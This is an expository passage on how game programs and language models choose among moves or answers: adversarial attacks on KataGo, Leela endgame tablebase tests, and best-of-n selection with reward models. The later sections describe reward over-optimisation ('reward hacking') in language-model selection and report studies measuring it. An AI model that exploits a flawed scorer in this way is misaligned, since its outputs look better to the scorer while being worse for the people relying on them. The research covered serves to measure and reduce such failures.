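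In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence in newer KataGo networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they might learn a local rule for evaluating groups that fails on large rings.

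For each defence, the researchers trained new attackers:

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attackers used ring-shaped groups, with differences that matter little to a human player, such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. The networks had learned to handle the versions in their training data without learning a rule that covered the rest. Another attacker found a new weakness in the December 2023 network. It could get the network to give away two stones at a disastrous moment, and it won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

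The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the network trained over the nine rounds when that network used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work. Their tests only cover networks up to May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable the latest versions of KataGo are.

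The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely explanation, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn what it overlooks. They haven't tested this directly, but it would fit the results in the solved games, where the errors were also concentrated in positions that self-play seldom reached.

### How much agreement is worth

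If the policy and one-step lookahead choose the same move, that is a reason to trust the move more, but a weaker one if the two methods tend to make mistakes in the same positions.

Suppose that each position has only two possible moves, one right and one wrong, and that each method is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of positions and both are right in 81 percent, so when they agree, they are wrong 1.2 percent of the time (1 in 82). If half of each method's errors occur in the same positions, both are wrong in 5 percent and both are right in 85 percent, so when they agree, they are wrong 5.6 percent of the time. If all their errors coincide, the methods always agree and are still wrong 10 percent of the time.

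In each of AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo, the policy and value outputs are likely to share errors because they use the same network body and learn from the same games. If a type of position is missing from those games, neither output is trained on it. Adding a third output or penalizing disagreement doesn't change this, and a penalty may remove disagreements that would have revealed an error.

An attacker who knows how to reach positions where the policy and value are both wrong can do so in most games, even if such positions are only one in a million in ordinary play. The rate of these errors in a program's own games is therefore a poor measure of the risk. KataGo had been in public use for years, as a playing partner and an analysis tool, before Wang and colleagues published their attack.

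Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the value output scores one move as lost and another as won, but the policy puts nearly all its probability on the move scored as lost, at least one of the outputs is wrong. Even without the policy, if the value output gives two mirror images of a tic-tac-toe position different values, at least one of those values is wrong. But a network can give both images the same wrong value, so matching values prove little.

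Better evidence comes from sources whose errors have different causes. The best is a solver, where one exists, such as an endgame tablebase for chess positions with few pieces. A network trained on different games can also help, as the attacker's more cautious value output did in Go. A second network trained in the same way is less useful. Grupen and colleagues found large errors in all three of their separately trained networks for 4×4 tic-tac-toe, and the ring attack worked, at least occasionally, on Go programs built by different teams.

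## Using search to settle a disagreement

Search uses the same network as the policy and one-step lookahead, so it isn't independent evidence about which of them is right. But it evaluates many later positions, and an error in one position's value may not recur in the positions that follow. Where the search reaches the end of the game, it uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate. A long enough search can therefore settle most disagreements, although a short one sometimes replaces a good move with a bad one.

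### How the prior and the value compete

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) gives a simple example from an endgame where each side has a king and a queen. Black can check with Qg1, which wins, or Qa1, which only draws. Leela's policy gives the drawing move a slightly higher prior, 0.1065 against 0.0974. The value output is much higher for the winning move, at 0.3477 against 0.0067 from Black's point of view.

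The search follows the move with the highest sum of average value and an exploration bonus, where the bonus is c · P · √N / (1 + n). Haque and colleagues used the default exploration constant c from Leela version 0.27 but don't report it. The calculation below uses c = 1.745, which Sandmann and colleagues list as the default for version 0.33. Leela raises c as visits accumulate, but it is still only about 1.79 after 400 visits.

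Suppose the position has had 25 visits, including one to each of these two moves.

| Move | Prior | Value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qa1 (draws) | 0.1065 | 0.0067 | 0.465 | 0.471 |
| Qg1 (wins) | 0.0974 | 0.3477 | 0.425 | 0.773 |

Qa1's higher prior gives it an advantage of 0.040, while Qg1's higher value gives it an advantage of 0.341. If each move had one visit, the priors would outweigh the values only when the position had more than 1,800 visits in total. If both values had stayed at their initial estimates, Qa1 would have received only about ten of the first 400 visits. Haque and colleagues found that Qg1 had the best average value after only a few passes.

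The prior's influence also fades as the search continues. If two moves each keep a fixed share of the visits, n grows in proportion to N, so both bonuses shrink roughly as 1/√N. Haque (2021) concludes in *On the Road to Perfection?*, the master's thesis behind the paper, that the value output rather than the policy guides a long search.

A prior has the most influence before a move's first visit. In the earlier invented example, a move with a prior of 1 percent was not visited until the search had made about 190 visits. Until a move's first visit, Leela gives it a substitute value somewhat below the value of the current position. In normal play, Leela also flattens the priors, so unlikely moves are visited sooner. Still, a small search can end without evaluating the best move, which can't happen in one-step lookahead.

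### Twenty million endgame positions

Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with endgame tablebases, so they knew the exact result of every move. They describe their test set as all unique legal positions in every nontrivial endgame with three or four pieces, kings included. According to the thesis, only three endgames with three pieces and six with four count as nontrivial. The set leaves out, for example, a lone king against a king and two other pieces, and rook against bishop, where the side with the bishop can never win. It also leaves out any position in which every legal move leads to the same result.

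The table shows the strong network's mistakes with the policy alone and with two sizes of search. A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The strong network is convolutional and was the best of its generation up to May 2021, but Leela's newer transformers have since overtaken it.

| Endgame | Positions | Policy alone | 400 passes | 1,600 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
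| Pawn, queen or rook against lone king | 54,031 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Total | 20,687,264 | 47,586 | 714 | 89 |

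The policy alone was wrong in 0.23 percent of positions, and 400 passes of search reduced the number of mistakes by 98.5 percent. However, a program that kept a winning position on every move but never made progress towards mate would be perfect by this count.

Haque and colleagues also tested an early network from the same training run, after only 60 updates. Its policy made about 2.06 million mistakes. A search of 400 passes reduced that to 171,949, and a search of 1,600 passes reduced it to 79,991. The strong network's policy made fewer mistakes with a single evaluation per move than the early network did with 1,600 passes.

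The policy's errors were most common among positions whose distance to mate is rare in the database, even when the mate was short. This could mean that such positions were also rare in training, but Haque didn't check the training games. In queen against rook, the only errors left after 400 passes were in positions with long mates. In some other endgames, a few errors also remained in positions with short mates.

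Errors became more common with a fifth piece. Haque sampled 1 percent of the positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, and tested the 830,716 that offered a real choice. The policy was wrong in 1.86 percent of them, and search reduced that to 0.086 percent with 400 passes and 0.028 percent with 1,600.

In a later tablebase test, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared newer versions of the two engines, Leela 0.29 and Stockfish 15.1, both set to a rating of 2850. Leela's policy made mistakes in 1.32 percent of won positions and 1.07 percent of drawn ones. With a queen against a lone king, it threw away the win in 173 of 18,081 positions, whereas the strong 2021 network made no mistakes in that endgame. The lower strength setting is the likely reason, so the test doesn't show whether Leela had improved. Both engines again made far fewer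 mistakes when they searched 400 nodes on a selection of four-piece positions.

### When a small search makes the choice worse

In the Qg1 example, the value output rated the right move highest, and the search only had to choose that move. Haque and colleagues describe three harder cases in which the value output rates the wrong move higher. In each of the four cases below, the first move wins and the second only draws.

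| Moves | Priors | Values | Policy prefers | Value prefers | Search plays a winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qg1 / Qa1 | 0.0974 / 0.1065 | 0.3477 / 0.0067 | Draw | Win | Almost at once |
| Kd3 / Kc3 | 0.2838 / 0.3229 | 0.8501 / 0.9144 | Draw | Draw | From about 12,000 passes |
| Kb5 / Kd6 | 0.0728 / 0.0702 | 0.2707 / 0.2834 | Win | Draw | Not at 400 passes, but at 800 |
| d4 / Kb3 | 0.3563 / 0.3480 | 0.1053 / 0.1457 | Win | Draw | From about 2,700 passes |

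In the second case, White has a pawn one square from promotion and is in check from a rook. Both outputs wrongly favour Kc3 over Kd3, which wins. Kd5 also wins, but its value is only 0.3855 and the search gives it few visits. Kc3 keeps the highest average value for the first 6,000 passes, and the search plays Kd3 only after about 12,000.

In the third and fourth cases, a player using the policy alone would have chosen correctly, but a small search picks the wrong move. In the fourth, d4's prior is only 0.0083 higher than Kb3's. After 400 visits split evenly between the two moves, that lead gives d4 an advantage of only about 0.0014 in the selection rule. The value output incorrectly rates Kb3 higher by 0.0404, so the search chooses Kb3.

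More search corrects the fourth case because the later positions are easier to evaluate. Each side has one pawn, and after d4 both pawns reach the far end and become queens. White then gives three checks, the last of which wins Black's new queen. The position after that check is 15 single moves from the start, and the value output scores it above 0.99. When the search reaches such positions, at around 2,200 passes, the average value of d4 jumps.

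An early correct answer can also disappear as the search grows. In a five-piece position that Haque examined, the policy and the value output both preferred a winning rook move, and the search chose it for the first 36 passes. It then switched to drawing moves and didn't return to a winning one until after 80,187 passes. Tests at 400, 800 and 1,600 passes would all have given the wrong answer.

In Go, even a search of 200,000 nodes can fail to find the winning move. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) tested the program on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can handle by splitting the board into independent regions, solving each one completely and combining the results. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) shows a position from this work with only one winning move. KataGo's policy gives that move 10 percent and three losing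 moves 35, 17 and 11 percent. The search switches among the three losing moves and never settles on the winning one, and its estimate of the chance of winning stays between about 30 and 34 percent, when the correct figure is 100 percent.

The same talk reports matches from 120 Go positions that White wins by half a point with perfect play. The exact solver won all 120 as White against KataGo with 100 nodes of search. When KataGo played White instead, it won 109 and lost 11.

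### Search budgets on forgotten puzzles

Chess tactics are easier for search than those long endgames. Sandmann and colleagues tested Leela on their 8,648 forgotten puzzles, where an intermediate layer of the network ranks the solution first but the final policy doesn't, and compared the results with 23,601 puzzles that the policy solves. They used the engine's default settings and counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the first move of the solution. A node is one position added to the search tree, so the node count roughly equals the number of network evaluations.

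A repeat of the test used priors from the second-to-last layer and the same value output. This shows how much the prior affects the amount of search needed to find the solution.

| Puzzles | Source of the priors | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer before the last | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
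| Solved by the policy | Final layer | 100% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved by the policy | Layer before the last | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

With a single node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the 0 and 100 percent results there follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles. Searching eight nodes solves more than half of the forgotten puzzles, but the last few percent take hundreds more. With the earlier layer's priors, eight nodes solve three-quarters. By 2,048 nodes, the results with the two sets of priors differ by only 0.2 points, which fits the selection rule, where the prior's influence fades as the search grows.

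In this test, search almost never replaces a correct policy move with a wrong one. At eight nodes, the engine fails about five of the 23,601 puzzles that the policy solves on its own. Positions like Haque and colleagues' third and fourth cases must therefore be rare among these puzzles, probably because a puzzle's solution usually leads to a clearly better position than any other move does.

These rates don't apply to every mistake the policy makes. Sandmann and colleagues kept only forgotten puzzles in which the policy gives more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution. Once the search tries the first move, the policy already favors the player's remaining moves. If the policy gave those later moves low probability too, the search could take much longer to find the winning move.

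### The 49 puzzles that the training search misses

Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's self-play search, which produces the policy's training labels, on the forgotten puzzles. The search stops when more visits barely change each move's share of the total, which took a median of 861 visits. The most visited move was the solution in all but 49 of the puzzles (99.4 percent). A check with Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49.

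In self-play, a low prior can't have kept the search from evaluating the solution at least once. Leela scores each untried move in the current position as a certain win until the search visits it, so the search in effect begins with a one-step lookahead over every legal move.

In most of the 49 cases, the value output rates the position after the solution as losing, so the search rarely returns to it. Suppose, for example, that the solution has a prior of 0.16 and a value of −0.6, while a quiet move has a prior of 0.50 and a value of 0. With the self-play setting of c = 2.0 and values that don't change, the solution gets about 14 of 861 visits. Its average value can rise only if those visits find a better continuation, and 14 visits may not search deep enough to find one.

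One-step lookahead would fail in these puzzles for the same reason if the value output rated any other move above the solution. The engine also fails to solve some similar positions in normal play. In 71 forgotten puzzles, it did not play the solution at any of the six budgets. With priors from the second-to-last layer, that number fell to 38, so a better prior can partly make up for a bad value.

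### Thirty-two nodes or one look at every move

With about 30 legal moves, a full one-step lookahead takes about as many evaluations as a 32-node search. The search divides its evaluations unevenly among the moves, so it may skip unlikely ones and check the opponent's replies to likely ones instead.

The 32-node search plays the solution in 78.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues don't report the rate for lookahead. The value output prefers the solution to the policy's choice in 97.0 percent of the puzzles, but lookahead also has to rank the solution above every other legal move. Its rate therefore can't be much above 97 percent and could be well below it. (The limit is approximate because they compared win probabilities, while lookahead normally subtracts the loss probability.)

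Lookahead could plausibly do better than 78.3 percent, because the win probability after the solution averages 75.6 percent, far above the averages for most other kinds of move. Search is also at a disadvantage at this budget because the engine plays the most visited move, which isn't always the one with the highest value. If the policy's top move receives the first 20 visits and the solution receives the next 11, the engine still plays the policy's top move.

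The best figures for lookahead come from a different test, Ruoss and colleagues' 10,000 puzzles, where lookahead eliminated 64 percent of the policy's failures for Leela's T82 network. But that test required the whole solution and included puzzles that no layer of the network solves, so the 64 percent can't be compared with the 78.3 percent here.

Even if lookahead clearly wins on forgotten puzzles, it might not be the better use of 30 evaluations in general. In a quiet position, checking the opponent's best replies may help more than evaluating 25 bad moves. Settling the question would require running both methods with the same number of evaluations on puzzles and on ordinary positions, and measuring the value lost per move.

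### A decision procedure

These results suggest the following order of steps for choosing a move. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, and what counts as a wide margin depends on the network.

1. Use an exact solver if one covers the position. In chess, tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces. If several moves win, choose one that makes progress towards mate, or towards the next capture or pawn move, so that the win doesn't run into the fifty-move rule.

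2. Accept the policy's top move if there is time for only one evaluation or if a mistake would cost little. Don't treat a high probability as proof, since the Nim network gave 97.4 percent to a losing move. A favourite only slightly ahead of the next move is a good reason to spend more evaluations.

3. Otherwise, check all legal moves once, and score finished games by the rules. If lookahead and the policy agree, play that move unless a mistake would be expensive. If lookahead prefers another move by a wide margin, play lookahead's choice. In the Qg1 case the margin was 0.34 and the value output was right. In the three cases where it was wrong, the margin was below 0.07. These are four hand-picked examples, so they show that the margin matters but don't set a threshold.

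4. Search deeper if the policy and lookahead disagree by a narrow margin, if one of the moves starts an exchange or a sacrifice, or if a mistake would be expensive. Make the search visit every legal move once before it concentrates on a few, as Leela does in self-play. Then keep doubling the budget, and compare the most visited move with the move that has the highest average value. If they differ, or if the choice is still changing, continue.

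For tactical positions, 800 nodes is a reasonable first budget, since it recovered 97.8 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Long endgames can need far more. A move that stays the same through several doublings of the search budget is usually good enough to play, but in Haque's five-piece position the search kept returning drawing moves through 11 doublings, from 37 passes to more than 75,000.

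## Choosing among answers with learned scorers in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so sampling from it can produce many different answers to the same question. In best-of-n selection, a program samples n complete answers, scores each one with a second network called a reward model, and keeps the answer with the highest score. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers where people have marked the better one, or on solutions labelled right or wrong.

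### Lookahead with a sampled list of moves

For a prompt x and sampled answers y₁ to yₙ, best-of-n picks

y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ), over the n sampled answers

where r is the reward model's score. This is the rule for choosing a move by action value. The prompt takes the place of the position, each answer takes the place of a move, the language model is the policy, and the reward model supplies the value. The score needs no change of sign because no opponent moves next. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, even call Ruoss and colleagues' action-value chess player "Ext-BoN", after the usual abbreviation for best-of-n.

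One-step lookahead evaluates every legal move, but best-of-n can score only the answers that the policy, here the language model, produces. In the mate in two where Leela's policy gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 percent, eight moves sampled from that policy would include it only 38 percent of the time.

### Scoring whole answers and single steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete answer, typically the probability that the answer is correct. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and a program combines the step scores, for example by multiplying them.

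Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that many process reward models are actually value models. A process reward model should judge whether a step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. One inexpensive way to label steps is to have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and record how often it succeeds. This label measures the chance of success, so it depends on which model finishes the solution, just as a chess value depends on who plays the remaining moves. A correct step gets a low label if the rest of the problem is hard, and a wrong step gets a high one if the model tends to recover from the error.

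This affects how to combine the step scores. Suppose three correct steps have success rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, because the problem gets easier as the solution proceeds. Their product is 0.4, although the finished solution is certain to be right. For scorers trained on such labels, Zhang and colleagues got better results from the last step's score than from the product.

They also compared three sources of step labels. They used each resulting scorer to choose among eight answers to each math question, and tested how well it found the first wrong step in a solution. The score on the second test is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

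| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Score for finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The scorers rank in the opposite order on the two tests, although their best-of-8 results are only a point apart. Best-of-8 accuracy counts only final answers, and language models often reach a right answer through a wrong step, so failing to detect that step doesn't lower a scorer's accuracy.

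### Does the scorer beat the most common answer?

Majority voting needs no reward model. It picks the final answer that occurs most often among the samples. With enough samples, this is the answer with the highest total probability under the language model, so majority voting is the counterpart of playing the policy's top move. Both methods fail when the most probable choice is wrong, and in that case drawing more samples makes majority voting more likely to pick the wrong answer. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that extra samples don't guarantee an improvement.

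In chess, lookahead beat the policy in all four self-play networks. Best-of-n has a much less consistent record against majority voting. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, sampled 128 answers per question from three language models and scored them with two reward models. These are the accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with standard errors of about 1.1 points:

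| Language model | Reward model | Best-of-128 | Majority vote | Majority of the bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ArmoRM | 52.2% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ArmoRM | 60.6% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRM | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 55.0% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |

Best-of-128 did worse than the vote in five of the six pairs, though one of those differences is too small to mean much. On four other benchmarks with Qwen and GRM, it did slightly better on three and worse on one.

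Best-of-n picks a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. If most samples are wrong, the wrong answers have more chances to score high by luck. On one question, a single sample from the Qwen model was right 30 percent of the time, and best-of-n was right less than 80 percent of the time however many answers it chose from.

The last column of the table shows results for the two methods combined. The program draws many random subsets of the 128 answers, finds the top-scoring answer in each, and takes the final answer that wins most often. One overrated answer can't decide the result unless it is in most of the subsets. The combination beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 setups.

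A better scorer can beat majority voting without this help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on seven benchmarks, majority voting over eight answers averaged 66.2 percent. All seven process reward models from other teams scored lower, between 61.6 and 64.9 percent. The researchers' own best model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 69.3 percent. At least one of the eight answers was right 74.7 percent of the time, so this model achieved only about a third of the improvement over voting that a perfect scorer would have.

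Voting doesn't work for written proofs because no two are the same. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had experts grade proofs of competition problems. They found that standard best-of-n selection raised the share of correct proofs from 26 to 36 percent, while ranking the proofs against one another raised it to 47 percent. Ranking may not always be better, since *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compared pairwise tournaments with scoring each proof separately and found that the better method varied with the dataset and the model.

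### What happens as n grows

A chess position has a fixed number of legal moves, but a program can sample as many answers from a language model as its computing power allows. The more answers it samples, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one is overrated. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then selected answers with the small models and measured the quality with the gold one. The gold score first rose with n and then fell, following

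gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d² is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). As the number of samples n increases, d grows slowly, from about 2.4 at 1,000 samples to about 3.2 at 60,000. The researchers chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and tested it at 60,000.

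Ordinary noise alone does not explain the fall. If quality and scoring error were independent and both normally distributed, picking the answer with the highest score would still improve quality on average, though quality would rise less than the score. For quality to fall, the errors must have rare extreme values or be worse for certain kinds of answers.

Later work has found the same rise and fall using correct answers instead of a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They also tried a remedy, a small network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. It reproduces the activity poorly on unusual answers, so the program subtracts its error from the score as a penalty. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at 512:

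| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, the program did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format. The low accuracies on MATH-500 also suggest that format matters there.

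Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the scorer's training data limits the gain. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In their theory, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the divergence that Gao and colleagues' formula calls d², M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, only more comparisons can raise this limit. They help slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by just 1.4. In the experiments, the best gain at any n did grow about that slowly. For the smallest scorer, ln M fits nearly as well as its square root, so the exact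 form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, instead of rising to a peak and then falling, true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the problem also affects models that control robots, where larger samples increasingly favoured overrated actions. Choosing at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, helped only modestly at n = 75. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a related method, picking at random among all answers above a threshold score, which in theory stops performance from falling as n grows.

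### Judging answers and producing them

Best-of-n is often justified by the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 language models on nine benchmarks, asking models to label answers correct or incorrect. Their measure is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

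Suppose that 60 percent of a model's answers are right. If a judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, about 82 percent of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong ones instead, the gain is only 3 points. A judge can have high accuracy without any gain. For example, when 90 percent of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90 percent accurate but has a gain of zero.

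The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. One possible reason for the small gains is that newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 models and in 1 to 2 percent of those from older Llama models. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most from judging.

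GPT-5's verdicts on proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' collection matched the human grades 90.8 percent of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other (90.4 percent). The 90.8 percent can't be compared directly with the 43 percent of proofs in the collection that were correct, because a judge that rejected every proof in a collection with that mix would be right 57 percent of the time.

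Some tests have found that models judge answers no better than they produce them, or even worse. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment that found no gap on factual questions, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a finding that models are better at writing the expected results of software tests than at telling which ones are correct. An advantage in judging can also disappear as the model that produces answers improves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to preserve it by using more computation to check new, difficult proofs and training the verifier on the results. The system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

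### A language model that scores chess moves

Schultz and colleagues' MAV is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained only on board-game positions written as text. Given a chess position, it lists the legal moves with a value for each and then names its choice. Its training values come from Stockfish, as in Ruoss and colleagues' work. The model also predicts which moves are legal. On puzzle positions, 99.9 percent of the moves it listed were legal, and it omitted almost no legal moves.

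Without search, MAV was rated 2923, almost the same as the 2926 of Ruoss and colleagues' network in the same tournament. With search, its rating rose to 2988 at 100 passes and 3209 at 2,000. The researchers estimated these ratings from games against Stockfish, so they aren't comparable with those in earlier sections. MAV reached 2923 using the average of its predicted values for each move. Using the single most probable value instead lowered the rating by 48 points. For a promising bishop sacrifice, MAV spread its probability over low, middling and high values, and the most probable value leaves out most of that spread.

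The search computes its priors from MAV's values, so comparing the two can't reveal an error. In one position, MAV rated a move to d6 highest, although only a capture on g6 wins. A version of MAV trained to write out a small search as text found the capture by looking one step further along three candidate moves.

### Where the comparison with games fails

Sampling can miss the best answer, and no reward model can select an answer that was not sampled. But sampling also has a benefit when n is small, because most samples are typical answers, which the scorer scores most reliably, whereas one-step lookahead has to evaluate blunders too.

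In chess, the rules or a deeper search can often settle a doubtful value. A finished answer has no later positions to examine, and for an essay or a piece of advice there may be no fact that settles which version is best. Schultz and colleagues call it an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation. Mathematics is closer to chess, but a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct proof. When Dekoninck and colleagues required both, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 dropped by almost 30 percent.

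Unlike AlphaZero's value output, a reward model often comes from another team and is trained on different data from the policy. The larger gains from having one model family judge another's answers suggest that this separation can reduce shared errors. But the reward model's training data may also lack the kind of answer that the language model produces, which makes its scores least reliable on the answers it has to compare.

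### Checks that carry over

The most direct way to check a scorer is with a labelled test set. The test should use the same language model, kind of questions and number of samples n as the real application, because a scorer that helps at n = 8 may do harm at n = 512. It should compare the accuracy of a single sample, the majority vote where one is possible, and best-of-n, and also report the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples. If the reasoning matters, the steps need labels too. Language models are a poor source for a list of all acceptable answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that they leave some out without any sign that the list is incomplete.

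The gap between the top score and the best score for a different final answer corresponds to the margin between two chess moves. Reward scores have no natural zero or unit, so a gap of 0.3 can't be interpreted until labelled examples show how often answers with that lead are right. Rakhsha and colleagues' random subsets offer an alternative that doesn't depend on the scale. If the winning answer keeps changing from subset to subset, the choice is unreliable.

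A second scorer helps most when it comes from a different model family and was trained on different data, because two scorers trained on the same comparisons may both reward length or confident formatting.

Finally, a tester can deliberately look for the scorer's errors, as Grupen and colleagues did by making AlphaZero play its worst moves. The simplest way is to sample far more answers than the application will and read the highest-scoring ones. Questions from outside the scorer's training subjects are worth including, since Yu and colleagues' reward model reduced accuracy moderately on school mathematics and to almost zero on BigBench-Hard.
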